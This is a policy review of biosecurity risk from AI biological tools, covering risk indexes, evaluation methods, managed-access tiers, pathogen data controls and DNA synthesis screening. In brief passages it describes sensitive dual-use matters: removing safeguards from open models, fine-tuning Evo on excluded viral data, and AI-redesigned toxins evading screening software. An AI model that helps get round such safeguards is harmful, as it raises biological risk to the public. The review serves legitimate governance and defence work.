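RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools it covers, or 23%, received the highest rating, Red. Several of these could help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case assessment, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend research competition, reports that protein engineering had the most tools in need of urgent attention.

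Most worrying, eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and alter them. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, cites a separate survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

The 23% figure for highly dangerous tools does not apply to all biological AI tools, because the researchers picked the 57 tools partly for their advanced and varied abilities. The score also counted availability, so a tool that anyone could download would rate higher than an equally capable one on a company's server. This makes Red tools more likely to be open. Zakaria presents the ratings as a way to decide which tools to test more thoroughly, and a Red rating does not mean that a tool can design a pandemic virus.

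Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues think this was a deliberate and sensible precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous free tools would help people who want to misuse them. But without the names, a university cannot look up a tool before installing it, and a developer cannot publicly dispute a rating.

RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to keep the assessments current. Automated web searches will eventually look for new tools, and a language model will screen their technical descriptions to identify candidates for expert review. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get more detail. Developers will have a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its features and release plans and suggests safeguards.

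The Observatory should shorten the delay between a tool's release and its assessment. The calculator could help more, because developers can use it before release, when they can still withhold the tool. But both depend on how well developers describe their own tools, and RAND says that a result from the calculator is not a safety certificate.

### The sceptics' evidence

Peppin and colleagues reviewed research up to late 2024 and concluded that biological harm from AI models was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They considered every stage of an attack, from intention to the release of a pathogen. Biological AI tools help mainly with design, and an attacker would still have to turn the design into a living organism, grow it and test it. This takes equipment, materials and practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues quote scientists from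 the Soviet weapons programme, who found it complicated to produce a new strain of bacteria even with a state's resources.

They also found that the tools were unreliable at the work they were built for. For example, programs that fit drug molecules to proteins did worse with AlphaFold's predicted structures than with experimental ones. Developers also have little good data for training better tools, because biological experiments are expensive and companies keep many results private.

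The point about laboratory work is more reassuring for some threats than others, because Peppin and colleagues rate the barrier to creating a new pathogen as high but the barrier to modifying an existing one as only medium. Their evidence on the quality of the tools is also almost two years old.

In March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine distinguished between the threats more carefully in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The table gives the committee's conclusions.

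| Possible misuse | What AI tools could do in early 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a toxin | Design new toxins and redesign known ones | Harm would probably be local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps predict a few specific features linked to severe disease | Too little data, and too many interacting causes |
| Designing a new virus | No tool could do this | No suitable training data known to exist |

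The committee worried most about the ability to design new viruses, because it could lead to an epidemic or pandemic, but thought this ability was the furthest away. The tools were best at designing toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

More recent findings give the sceptics some support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reported in 2026 that large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, and did poorly on cases very different from their training data. Someone designing a more dangerous virus would need good predictions of this kind.

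But NTI also found that tools built for one task still beat large, broad models at that task. Regulators should therefore not infer from a large model's poor results that all tools predict viruses badly. Some developers leave pathogen data out of training as a precaution, which may explain some of the poor results. If so, someone with that data could reduce the weakness.

### AI-designed viruses

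By September 2025, researchers had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made the viruses in a laboratory and showed that some could infect and kill *E. coli*. *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), an article from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates.

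The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome. Six months earlier, the National Academies had found no tool that could design a new virus. The work had a legitimate purpose, since doctors hope to use bacteriophages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI can design a working virus, but weak evidence that it could design one that could cause a pandemic. The bacteriophages were based on natural templates and only had to infect bacteria in a laboratory. A pandemic virus would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread from person to person. The National Academies found that models were poor at predicting how viruses spread and cause disease.

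Even so, the bacteriophage work comes close to a result that the National Academies had listed as a reason to reassess the risk. They recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the US government decides in advance which developments should lead to which checks. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself, the government should assess whether the model could help someone develop a weapon.

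Other conditions in the strategy concern data. For example, if scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, the government should test whether models can use those links to predict or design more harmful viruses. Watching for new data is a sensible way to get early warnings, because a dataset may become public well before anyone trains a dangerous model on it. AlphaFold, for instance, could not have existed without the Protein Data Bank.

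### Facts and attitudes to risk

Qureshi and colleagues contrast Peppin's review with the view in other work that AI is highly likely to significantly help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Some of this disagreement is about facts, namely how well the tools work on real pathogens and how much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in the laboratory work.

Researchers also disagree about whose ability to cause harm would increase most. Peppin and colleagues expect the risk from biological AI tools to come mainly from states and other sophisticated users, who could cause more serious harm with them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, considers the most immediate risk to be that people would need less skill to cause harm, because language models and open biological tools can help them plan their work and fix problems.

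People can agree on the facts and still describe the risk very differently. Suppose an attack requires three steps, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all three succeed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A tool that raises the chance of success at the design step to 40% raises the overall chance to 0.4%. One expert can correctly call this a fourfold increase, while another can correctly say that an attempt would still fail 99.6% of the time.

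More research would not settle which of those numbers a government should act on. Someone worried about a pandemic may want to restrict a tool before there is proof of harm, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, while someone worried about losing treatments may want better evidence first. The National Academies warned against restricting biological research unnecessarily and recommended that the government fund advanced biological AI tools and public data for training them.

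The case for caution is strongest when a tool predicts dangerous traits in pathogens and its developer has not yet released it. Delaying release by a few months for testing would then do little harm compared with an irreversible mistake. The case is much weaker for a tool that thousands of people already have, or for one like AlphaFold that predicts the shapes of proteins in general.

The two sides are closer on what to study. Peppin and colleagues said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk, and recommended paying more attention to models built for biology than to every general-purpose model. They also wanted researchers to study how a tool affects the whole process of causing harm. Qureshi and colleagues did part of this for ESM3 by matching its abilities to particular steps in that process.

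### Why a direct test can be dangerous

Experiments could answer many of the factual questions, but testing a dangerous design or prediction may require making what it describes. If a laboratory tested an AI tool's prediction that a mutation helps a virus spread, and the prediction was correct, the laboratory would have created a more dangerous virus.

The result would also be dangerous, because publishing it would show everyone which mutation works. Before the test, that mutation was one of many that the model might have suggested, and most of them might not work.

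The law can also prevent such tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development may unintentionally break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Governments may be freer to do this work, but they often classify the results, so university scientists and most developers cannot learn from them.

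CASP avoids these problems when it tests AlphaFold's accuracy. For riskier tools, testers need substitutes that reveal something about dangerous abilities without using them.

### What safer tests can show

Halstead proposed surveying published research as one substitute for direct testing. The Global Risk Index used a similar approach to compare 57 tools without making any of their designs. But such a survey can miss dangerous uses that a developer did not think to report.

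Testers can also use questions that scientists have already answered. They might use a model to predict the effects of mutations that laboratories have measured, after checking that the measurements were not in its training data. Peppin and colleagues similarly suggest training a model only on data from before a certain date and testing it on later discoveries. With these methods, testers can calculate how often the model is right without anyone having to make a new organism.

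This method reveals less about designs unlike anything scientists have measured, which may be the most worrying ones. The scores can also be sensitive, because a public ranking of models by how well they predict dangerous mutations would help defenders choose a tool for vaccine research but would also help attackers choose which one to download.

A third approach is to replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives making a medicine and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. Testers might ask a design tool for a harmless enzyme with a particular property, then make the enzyme. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop that RAND and NTI held in Paris, also discusses safe proxy environments for testing.

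A test of this kind needs a comparison group, because results from the new tool alone don't measure uplift. Suppose biologists using a new tool get 12 working enzymes from 100 designs. If similar biologists using older tools get two, the new tool makes a large difference, but if they get 11, it makes almost none, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Testers then have to decide how much the harmless task reveals about the dangerous one. The bacteriophage experiment is a good substitute test of whether AI can design a virus, because it produced real viruses that do not infect people. But it cannot show how much harder a human virus would be to design. The tool might do much worse because the biology is more complicated, or better if its developer had more data on human viruses.

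Most tests also examine one tool at a time, but a real project might combine several. A design tool with a high failure rate could become more useful when paired with one that predicts which designs will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

### DeepMind's consultation on AlphaFold 3

Another substitute is to ask specialists. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts before launching AlphaFold 3 and concluded that the model did not materially increase risk compared with existing structure predictors.

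Expert consultation suited AlphaFold 3 fairly well. A specialist could consider which harmful projects had been held back by not knowing how proteins bind other molecules, and whether an older tool or an experimental structure would have supplied that information. No one had to make a pathogen to answer those questions. Experts can also point out misuses the developers have missed, since people who build neural networks may know little about how weapons programmes work.

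If no one has measured how much a weapons programme gains from better structure prediction, consulting 50 experts can produce only informed guesses. The guesses may agree because the experts have read the same few studies. DeepMind also chose whom to consult, and it had an interest in releasing the model.

Comparing a new model only with the latest tools can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases made a harmful project 10% easier than the one before, no single release would look important, but together they would make the project about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). A developer could detect this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2020.

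A government could make consultations more reliable by choosing some of the experts itself. It could also ask developers to publish the questions they asked the experts, the main disagreements, and the findings that would change their conclusion. Most of this would not reveal anything dangerous. Publishing this would let other scientists see whether the experts had considered only the planned release or also what might happen if the weights became public.

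### How much risk is acceptable?

Even a perfect evaluation could only measure how much risk a tool adds. Somebody would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable given the tool's benefits. Without that decision, a developer can test a model carefully and extensively, then release it whatever the results.

Suppose a tool increases the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people by one in 100,000. That adds an average of ten deaths a year. If the tool also speeds up vaccine research enough to save an average of 50 lives a year, a regulator who compares only averages would allow it. Another regulator might refuse, because a pandemic does damage that a count of deaths leaves out, or because the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

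The estimate may also be badly wrong, because current tests are nowhere near precise enough to rule out a tenfold error. If the true increase in risk is one in 10,000, the average rises to 100 deaths a year and even the first regulator would refuse. A regulator therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases as well as a limit on risk.

Such judgments already affect decisions, though people do not always state them openly. DeepMind had to decide how large an increase in risk would be "material", and the Global Risk Index had to set the boundary between Amber and Red, neither of which can be determined from biology alone.

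Attal-Juncqua and colleagues discuss if-then rules, which let a regulator act when nobody can fully quantify the danger. The regulator checks whether a model has a particular ability, such as predicting how easily a virus spreads. If it does, the developer has to do more testing or restrict access. Checking for an ability is much easier than calculating the chance of a pandemic, although the choice of ability still reflects a view about how much risk to accept.

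The regulator should set the limit before the developer sees the test results, because a company that has spent years on a model has good reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour. Governments should also have the final say on the limit, because a pandemic would harm many people who had never used the tool.

The National Academies' condition about viruses depends on whether a model can generate them "predictably". A biologist might call a model predictable if one design in ten works, while an engineer might call the same model unreliable. To apply this condition, a regulator would need to specify a success rate, the kinds of virus that count, and how much laboratory work the designers may do to reach that rate.

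## Can access be matched to risk?

Managed access is a middle option between publishing a risky tool in full and withholding it entirely. Only users who meet stated conditions get the model, and the conditions grow stricter with the risk. DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 work a little like this, but they mostly separate companies from universities, which does little to identify who might cause harm.

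*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) instead sets out conditions that depend on risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published it in January 2026, after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Developers can choose whether to adopt it.

### Four levels of risk

The conditions depend on how much a tool could contribute to misuse and how much of the tool the user receives. In the table, "full model" means the code, training data and weights.

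| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that works across many forms of life but has no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
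| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy to evade existing immunity, and probably wouldn't work on other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to want the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to want the tool |

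To choose a level, developers compare their tool with a list of possible misuses adapted from the Global Risk Index, such as designing a more harmful toxin. They should consider a higher level if the tool learned from new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. New data matter because good data on pathogens are scarce, so a model trained on results nobody else has may be able to do something no other model can.

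NTI's framework ranks tools very differently from a compute threshold, because it ignores compute and treats the ability to produce new designs as a reason for caution. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) in the United States, compares AlphaFold 3 with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train, which exceeded the threshold for biological models in the 2023 US order. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20, about 1/645 as many, and so fell below it.

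No measurable boundary separates "low" from "medium", so two laboratories could rate the same tool differently, and a developer who wants to publish has a reason to choose the lower rating. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point and acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment.

### Checking who the user is

The checks build on one another:

- To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person passes an automated check of an email address or phone number and shows a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address may be enough.
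- To show a reason for access, the person also confirms their identity more firmly, for example by video call or with government identification. The developer looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.
- To show a specific project, the person also provides evidence such as grant documents, or the name of a colleague who knows the plans.

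A virologist who wanted to download a level 4 model would have to pass all three sets of checks. She wouldn't need to submit project documents to use the same model through an API. Companies that make DNA to order already carry out similar checks. For sequences resembling a pathogen's, their checks are often stricter than those NTI proposes even for level 4, because they supply physical material.

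### Why weights need stricter conditions than an API

The owner of an API can count requests, ask heavy users for more information, flag requests that involve dangerous pathogens, and close accounts. None of this is possible once a user has downloaded the weights. From level 2 upwards, NTI therefore requires API users to meet only the conditions that apply to the full model one level down.

Monitoring works better when the owner knows who the user is. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, point out that software cannot reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous, and that comparing it with known pathogens misses unfamiliar designs. They want software to flag suspicious results so that a person can compare them with the user's stated purpose. If a researcher working on an influenza vaccine generated sequences resembling viral proteins, the reviewer would let the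 work continue, but the same sequences would look strange from someone who had signed up to study mitochondria.

That kind of review isn't possible for NTI's level 2 APIs, which anyone can use without checks. The owner has no stated purpose to compare with the results, and a blocked user can return under another name. Asking for a confirmed email address and a sentence about the planned work would help and take little effort.

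Releasing weights is also irreversible. A licence can forbid redistribution, but the developer can't retrieve copies from people who ignore it. Removing dangerous material from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, but Rivera reports that somebody fine-tuned the model on such viruses shortly after its release.

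A developer can always open a closed model later. If a tool rated level 2 turns out to deserve level 4, the owner can tighten the conditions of API access the same day, but the new rating changes almost nothing once the weights are public. When the rating is uncertain, it is better to start with an API and set a date for deciding whether to release the weights. Researchers who need the full model have to wait, so the date should be reasonably close.

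Publishing the code and data without the weights is a possible compromise, but only for models that are expensive to train.

### Where AlphaFold 3 and other models would fall

Carter and Butchello mention AlphaFold 3 as an example of tiered access at a company, but they don't give it a risk level. It appears to belong at level 1 because it closely resembles their example for that level, in that it predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. It also was trained on public data and does not propose new molecules. If it does belong at level 1, everyone, including drug companies, could have the full model, and DeepMind would need to justify its restrictions on commercial grounds.

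AlphaFold 3 arguably belongs at level 2, because it works on proteins from any organism and NTI counts generality as a risk factor. DeepMind's arrangement looks rather like level 2, with a web server for the public and weights available on request to identified people. But a vaccine company is also an identifiable, legitimate user, and there is no biosecurity reason to exclude it at either level.

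A broad protein model such as ESM3 is closest to the level 2 example. Its developer keeps the larger versions behind an API, as level 2 allows. The developer also removed viral and other potentially worrying proteins from the training data for the small version, which researchers can download. According to Rivera, this hardly affected the small version's general performance but made it much worse at predicting the fitness of viruses. This supports treating the small version as level 1, but only weakly if fine-tuning can restore the ability.

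NTI's level 2 example also involves a model that nobody has validated in a laboratory. A genome model whose designs had worked, as the AI-designed bacteriophages did, might qualify for a higher level.

Suppose a laboratory measures how thousands of mutations affect a dangerous virus's ability to infect human cells, and trains a model on the results. This model would be at level 4 because of both its subject and its data. Keeping it entirely secret would deprive vaccine developers of a useful tool. Under the framework, a vaccine team with a documented project could have the full model, and other virologists with a good reason could send it requests.

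### How many tools have safeguards

Very few biological AI tools have any safeguards against misuse, although the exact figure depends on what is counted. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models (*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*). Epoch AI's newer and larger catalogue lists safeguards for 3.2% of models, or about 38. More than half of those are leading general-purpose language models.

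Only 1.4% of the other models, about 17 specialised ones, have a safeguard. Developers applied safety techniques after the main training to about 11 of them, left dangerous sequences out of the training data for six, and filtered requests or results at run time for one. Epoch AI did not test whether these safeguards work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* observes that developers generally choose safeguards case by case, with no outside testing.

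The catalogue may miss some safeguards. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from papers, and its staff checked every safeguard the model extracted. This should have removed false positives, but it would not catch safeguards that the model overlooked or that were not mentioned in the papers.

A low share isn't alarming in itself, because NTI's standard allows level 1 tools to be released without any restrictions, and Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. It would be more useful to know how many of the high-risk tools have safeguards, but the public catalogue doesn't show this because Epoch AI gives the details only to people with a legitimate interest. The Global Risk Index comes closer, since it found that most of its highest-rated tools were fully open.

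### What the checks cost

Carter and Butchello studied six cases in which organisations had managed access to biological tools or data, or were considering it. The smaller organisations cited cloud computing costs, legal fees for licences, and staff time, though their framework gives no figures.

One small organisation built a tool that disguises the sequences of dangerous proteins, to test DNA screening. Its staff had already spent time planning access, and it expected each new applicant to take more. A foundation that shares datasets paid for a lot of legal work because its contributors wanted different terms, and it was still worried about liability. Two US national laboratories reported no such difficulties because they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures.

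Checking applicants may take the most total time where the risk is lowest. If a popular level 2 tool attracts 2,000 applicants a year and each takes 15 minutes to check, the work comes to 500 hours. A level 4 tool with 40 applicants, each taking five hours, would need 200. A university group whose students leave every few years would struggle to keep either service running.

Rivera considers cost the biggest obstacle for academic developers, and says they may not be equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy. Shared platforms are the best answer to both problems. One platform could host many tools, use a standard licence and employ people who know how to check applicants. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for such platforms and to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly.

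The choice of host matters as well. Rivera favours the US national laboratories for future high-risk tools, because they have powerful computers and experience with classified research. But some people NTI interviewed thought foreign scientists might be reluctant to use a platform run by the US government. One said scientists might not want to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Scientists with these concerns may find it easier to trust an international body such as the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and has committed to a platform of its own.

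### Who would be left out

A professor at a famous university can pass NTI's checks in minutes, but a capable scientist at a new institute in a poor country may have no familiar employer, few publications and no grant. Carter and Butchello recognise this bias and recommend flexible criteria. One of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decision rather than automated checks.

They also argue that an API can make access fairer. Free weights are of little use to someone without the programming skills or computers to run them, but that person could still use a well-designed website. This is a good argument for offering an API, but it doesn't help scientists whom the API's owner turns away.

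Feldman and colleagues would have researchers apply through their institutions, which would vouch for them and risk losing access if a researcher misused a tool. Universities know their own staff better than a developer does. Small companies and independent researchers could find an established institution to sponsor them, or pay a third party to vet them. But a university that sponsors an outsider takes on a risk and may gain nothing, so it has good reason to refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a possible sign of risk, which could penalise people who simply lack connections. Letting applicants appeal to the platform would reduce that danger.

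Affiliation checks are also least effective against the state programmes and laboratory insiders whom Moulange and colleagues worried about most. A weapons programme could put forward real scientists who have institutional email addresses, publications and official project documents. Checking projects and monitoring use might expose one employee acting alone, but would be much less effective if the whole institution were involved. Managed access can keep out unaffiliated people and make others easier to trace, but it can't guarantee that every approved user is harmless.

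### Can other scientists still check the work?

Using AlphaFold 3 as his example, Rivera argues that closed hosting prevents proper peer review and stops researchers from adapting a model or combining it with other tools. He also warns that other groups may waste time rebuilding a model they can't access.

These are strong objections to offering a model only through an API, but NTI's framework doesn't require that. It allows some users to have the full model at every level, and Carter and Butchello want platforms to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access. Some APIs also let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights.

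Journals would have to cooperate. A US national laboratory with a restricted model of how epidemics spread told NTI that few journals would publish its results without open access to the model. Researchers choosing between a safer release and a publication will often choose the publication. Journals could accept access through a managed platform instead, provided that reviewers and later critics can run the model on the same terms.

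### When an open version exists

If anyone can download an equally capable tool, restricting access to another one inconveniences honest users without stopping those who would misuse it. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 became much less effective once open substitutes appeared. Feldman and colleagues concede that their system works only for models that stay on a host's servers.

Managed access is most useful for models that are hard to copy, as those at level 4 often are. Rebuilding a model based on unpublished pathogen experiments would mean repeating the experiments or getting hold of the data. Even if someone managed this, a few months' delay may give others time to prepare defences. Restricting a tool that already has an open equivalent will often add very little protection.

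The framework is also voluntary, so one developer who publishes a risky tool can undo the caution of several others. Funders could change this by making managed access a condition of grants for level 3 and 4 projects. They would know about a project before anyone trained the model, so they could also pay for hosting from the start.

### What EBRC and RAND proposed

Two proposals from September 2025 gave managed access a smaller role. In EBRC's white paper, Rivera concluded that managed access was "not the most appropriate control" for current tools. He wanted US agencies to work out how someone could use a biological tool to cause harm, then identify the abilities that would allow this and develop tests for them. Until then, developers could not know which tools to restrict or whom to keep out. He still wanted the national laboratories to prepare tiered access for more dangerous future tools.

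Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, a working paper for RAND, compared many possible measures by how feasible they were and how much they would achieve. The version published in a journal, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), lists seven priorities:

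- removing dangerous knowledge from models
- filtering what goes into and comes out of design tools
- using AI agents for biosecurity work
- paying people who find safety flaws
- enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment
- improving the detection of outbreaks and the tracing of their origins
- checking records of how a sequence was designed before making the DNA

RAND's list of priorities doesn't include managed access, but some of the measures on it would work poorly without it. A user who has a model's weights can switch off a filter and doesn't have to keep honest records of a design. RAND therefore seems to assume that somebody keeps the riskiest tools on a server.

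EBRC and NTI disagree most about tools at level 2. NTI would ask a university group to register everyone who downloads a broad protein model, while Rivera would probably leave the model open until someone had described a specific danger. Rivera's position is stronger here, because registration would take the group time and would hardly slow a skilled attacker. NTI is more persuasive about level 4, where the danger is easier to describe, there are few users to check, and a mistaken release can't be reversed. A developer with a model trained on pathogen experiments shouldn't wait for a government to finish its list of dangerous abilities.

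## Can controls on data and DNA synthesis do what controls on models cannot?

Managed access does little about models that people have already downloaded or can cheaply rebuild. Some biosecurity researchers would therefore add controls on the data used to train models and on the DNA synthesis needed to make what they design. A model that predicts how viruses spread has to learn from data on viruses, and the most informative data come from slow, expensive experiments. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, which usually takes DNA from a company or from a machine that prints it.

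### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

A developer can leave risky data out of training without waiting for a law. EvolutionaryScale did this with viral proteins for the downloadable ESM3, which made the model worse on viruses but hardly changed its general performance. The developers of Evo and Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, or roughly how well a virus with a given mutation still functions.

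Vaccine developers lose the most. A team that wants to know which mutations a virus could survive gets as little help from these models as an attacker does.

If a model trained without a dataset performs poorly, the missing data may not be the cause, since large biological models tend to predict the effects of viral mutations badly anyway. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the dataset and once without it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the evidence so far as early and ask for systematic tests of this kind.

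Outsiders may also add the excluded data to an open model later, as somebody did with Evo. And even if one developer leaves the data out, another can train on the same public files. This is why some researchers want to control the data itself.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety principles for early genetic engineering.

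A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, with many of the same authors, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
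| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening before any access |

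Each level also adds technical safeguards to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the organisation holding the data would log each user's activity, limit how much anyone can download at once, and look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download shortly before a scientist leaves a job. At BDL-2, it would add physical security keys and hidden marks in the data that help investigators trace a leak.

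From BDL-3 upwards, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer system, where the data would stay, and somebody would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained in the environment would also stay there, so controlling the data would also control the model. Nobody has yet shown that such environments can support very large training runs.

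Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. In their view, earlier American rules on risky research required scientists and committees to make vague judgments, such as whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. The board would instead name the virus families, traits and quantities of data that put a project at each level. Researchers would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. Private companies would have to follow the same rules as universities.

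The lower levels need more work. The examples for BDL-1 include the structures of viral proteins, whether measured or predicted, so a plant scientist who ran AlphaFold on a newly discovered crop virus might produce restricted data. Restricting the structure makes sense if the virus's sequence is also restricted, but if the sequence is public, anyone with AlphaFold 2 can repeat the prediction in minutes. BDL-1 would also cover much ordinary research on plant and animal disease, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of restricting very little. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary, and the board could reasonably start with BDL-3 and BDL-4.

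### Objections to restricting data

Vaccine researchers need much of the same data as someone designing a more dangerous virus. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that qualified researchers would keep their access, and that governments should lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exemption would help during an outbreak, but much of the work on vaccines happens earlier, when researchers would depend on quick approval of their data requests. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months. Bloomfield and colleagues cite that experience as the reason for guaranteed deadlines and appeals.

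Another objection is that the internet already holds a great deal of data on dangerous viruses. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it avoids the hopeless task of withdrawing old files. This limit makes the proposal practical but leaves it unable to weaken any model that developers could build today.

How much controls on data could achieve depends on whether models will learn something from future experiments that they can't learn from existing data. Bloomfield and colleagues think they will. Cells and organisms are so complicated that a genome alone is seldom enough to predict how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people, so a model should need measurements that link the genome to those effects. But the researchers acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and cite the work on AI-designed bacteriophages. If models can learn enough from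 large amounts of ordinary sequence data, the data levels would have to change.

Cost is a third problem, especially for poorer countries. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories can use, with fees covering some of the running costs. That would solve the problem for a small American laboratory but do less for a scientist in a poor country, who might have to pay a foreign platform, and wait for its approval, to study a virus first found in her own region. Bloomfield and colleagues also say that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Governments in poorer countries would have more reason to adopt such rules if they helped to run the platforms and their scientists paid nothing.

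Controls on data might give scientists more open models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model is less worrying if the data needed to make it dangerous are controlled. Restricting access to a few datasets would be worthwhile if it let developers publish most biological AI tools in full, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2.

### What a DNA company checks

Biologists routinely order DNA over the internet from companies that make the requested sequence chemically and post it to them. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the first steps towards screening these orders followed a 2002 experiment in which scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. By the mid-2000s, private groups were developing screening software that companies could choose to use.

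ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains how companies usually screen DNA orders. The company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. A match doesn't have to end in refusal, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, describes the government's guidance in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The guidance recommends checking the legitimacy of everyone who receives such material, including people who get it from the original customer, and keeping records of each transfer.

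A DNA synthesis company can screen an order without knowing where the sequence came from. The checks are the same whether the customer copied it from a scientific paper, followed a chatbot's advice or used an open design tool. Screening therefore also covers threats that don't involve AI, and it still works after a developer has lost control of a model. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from open language models. She treats control of materials as one of four layers of defence, along with control of information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who carried it out.

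### When the software misses a threat

In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team designed the proteins on computers but did not make them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences. The team kept the sensitive data out of the paper and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss-based organisation that checks who is requesting the data before sharing them. This arrangement is a much smaller version of what Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data.

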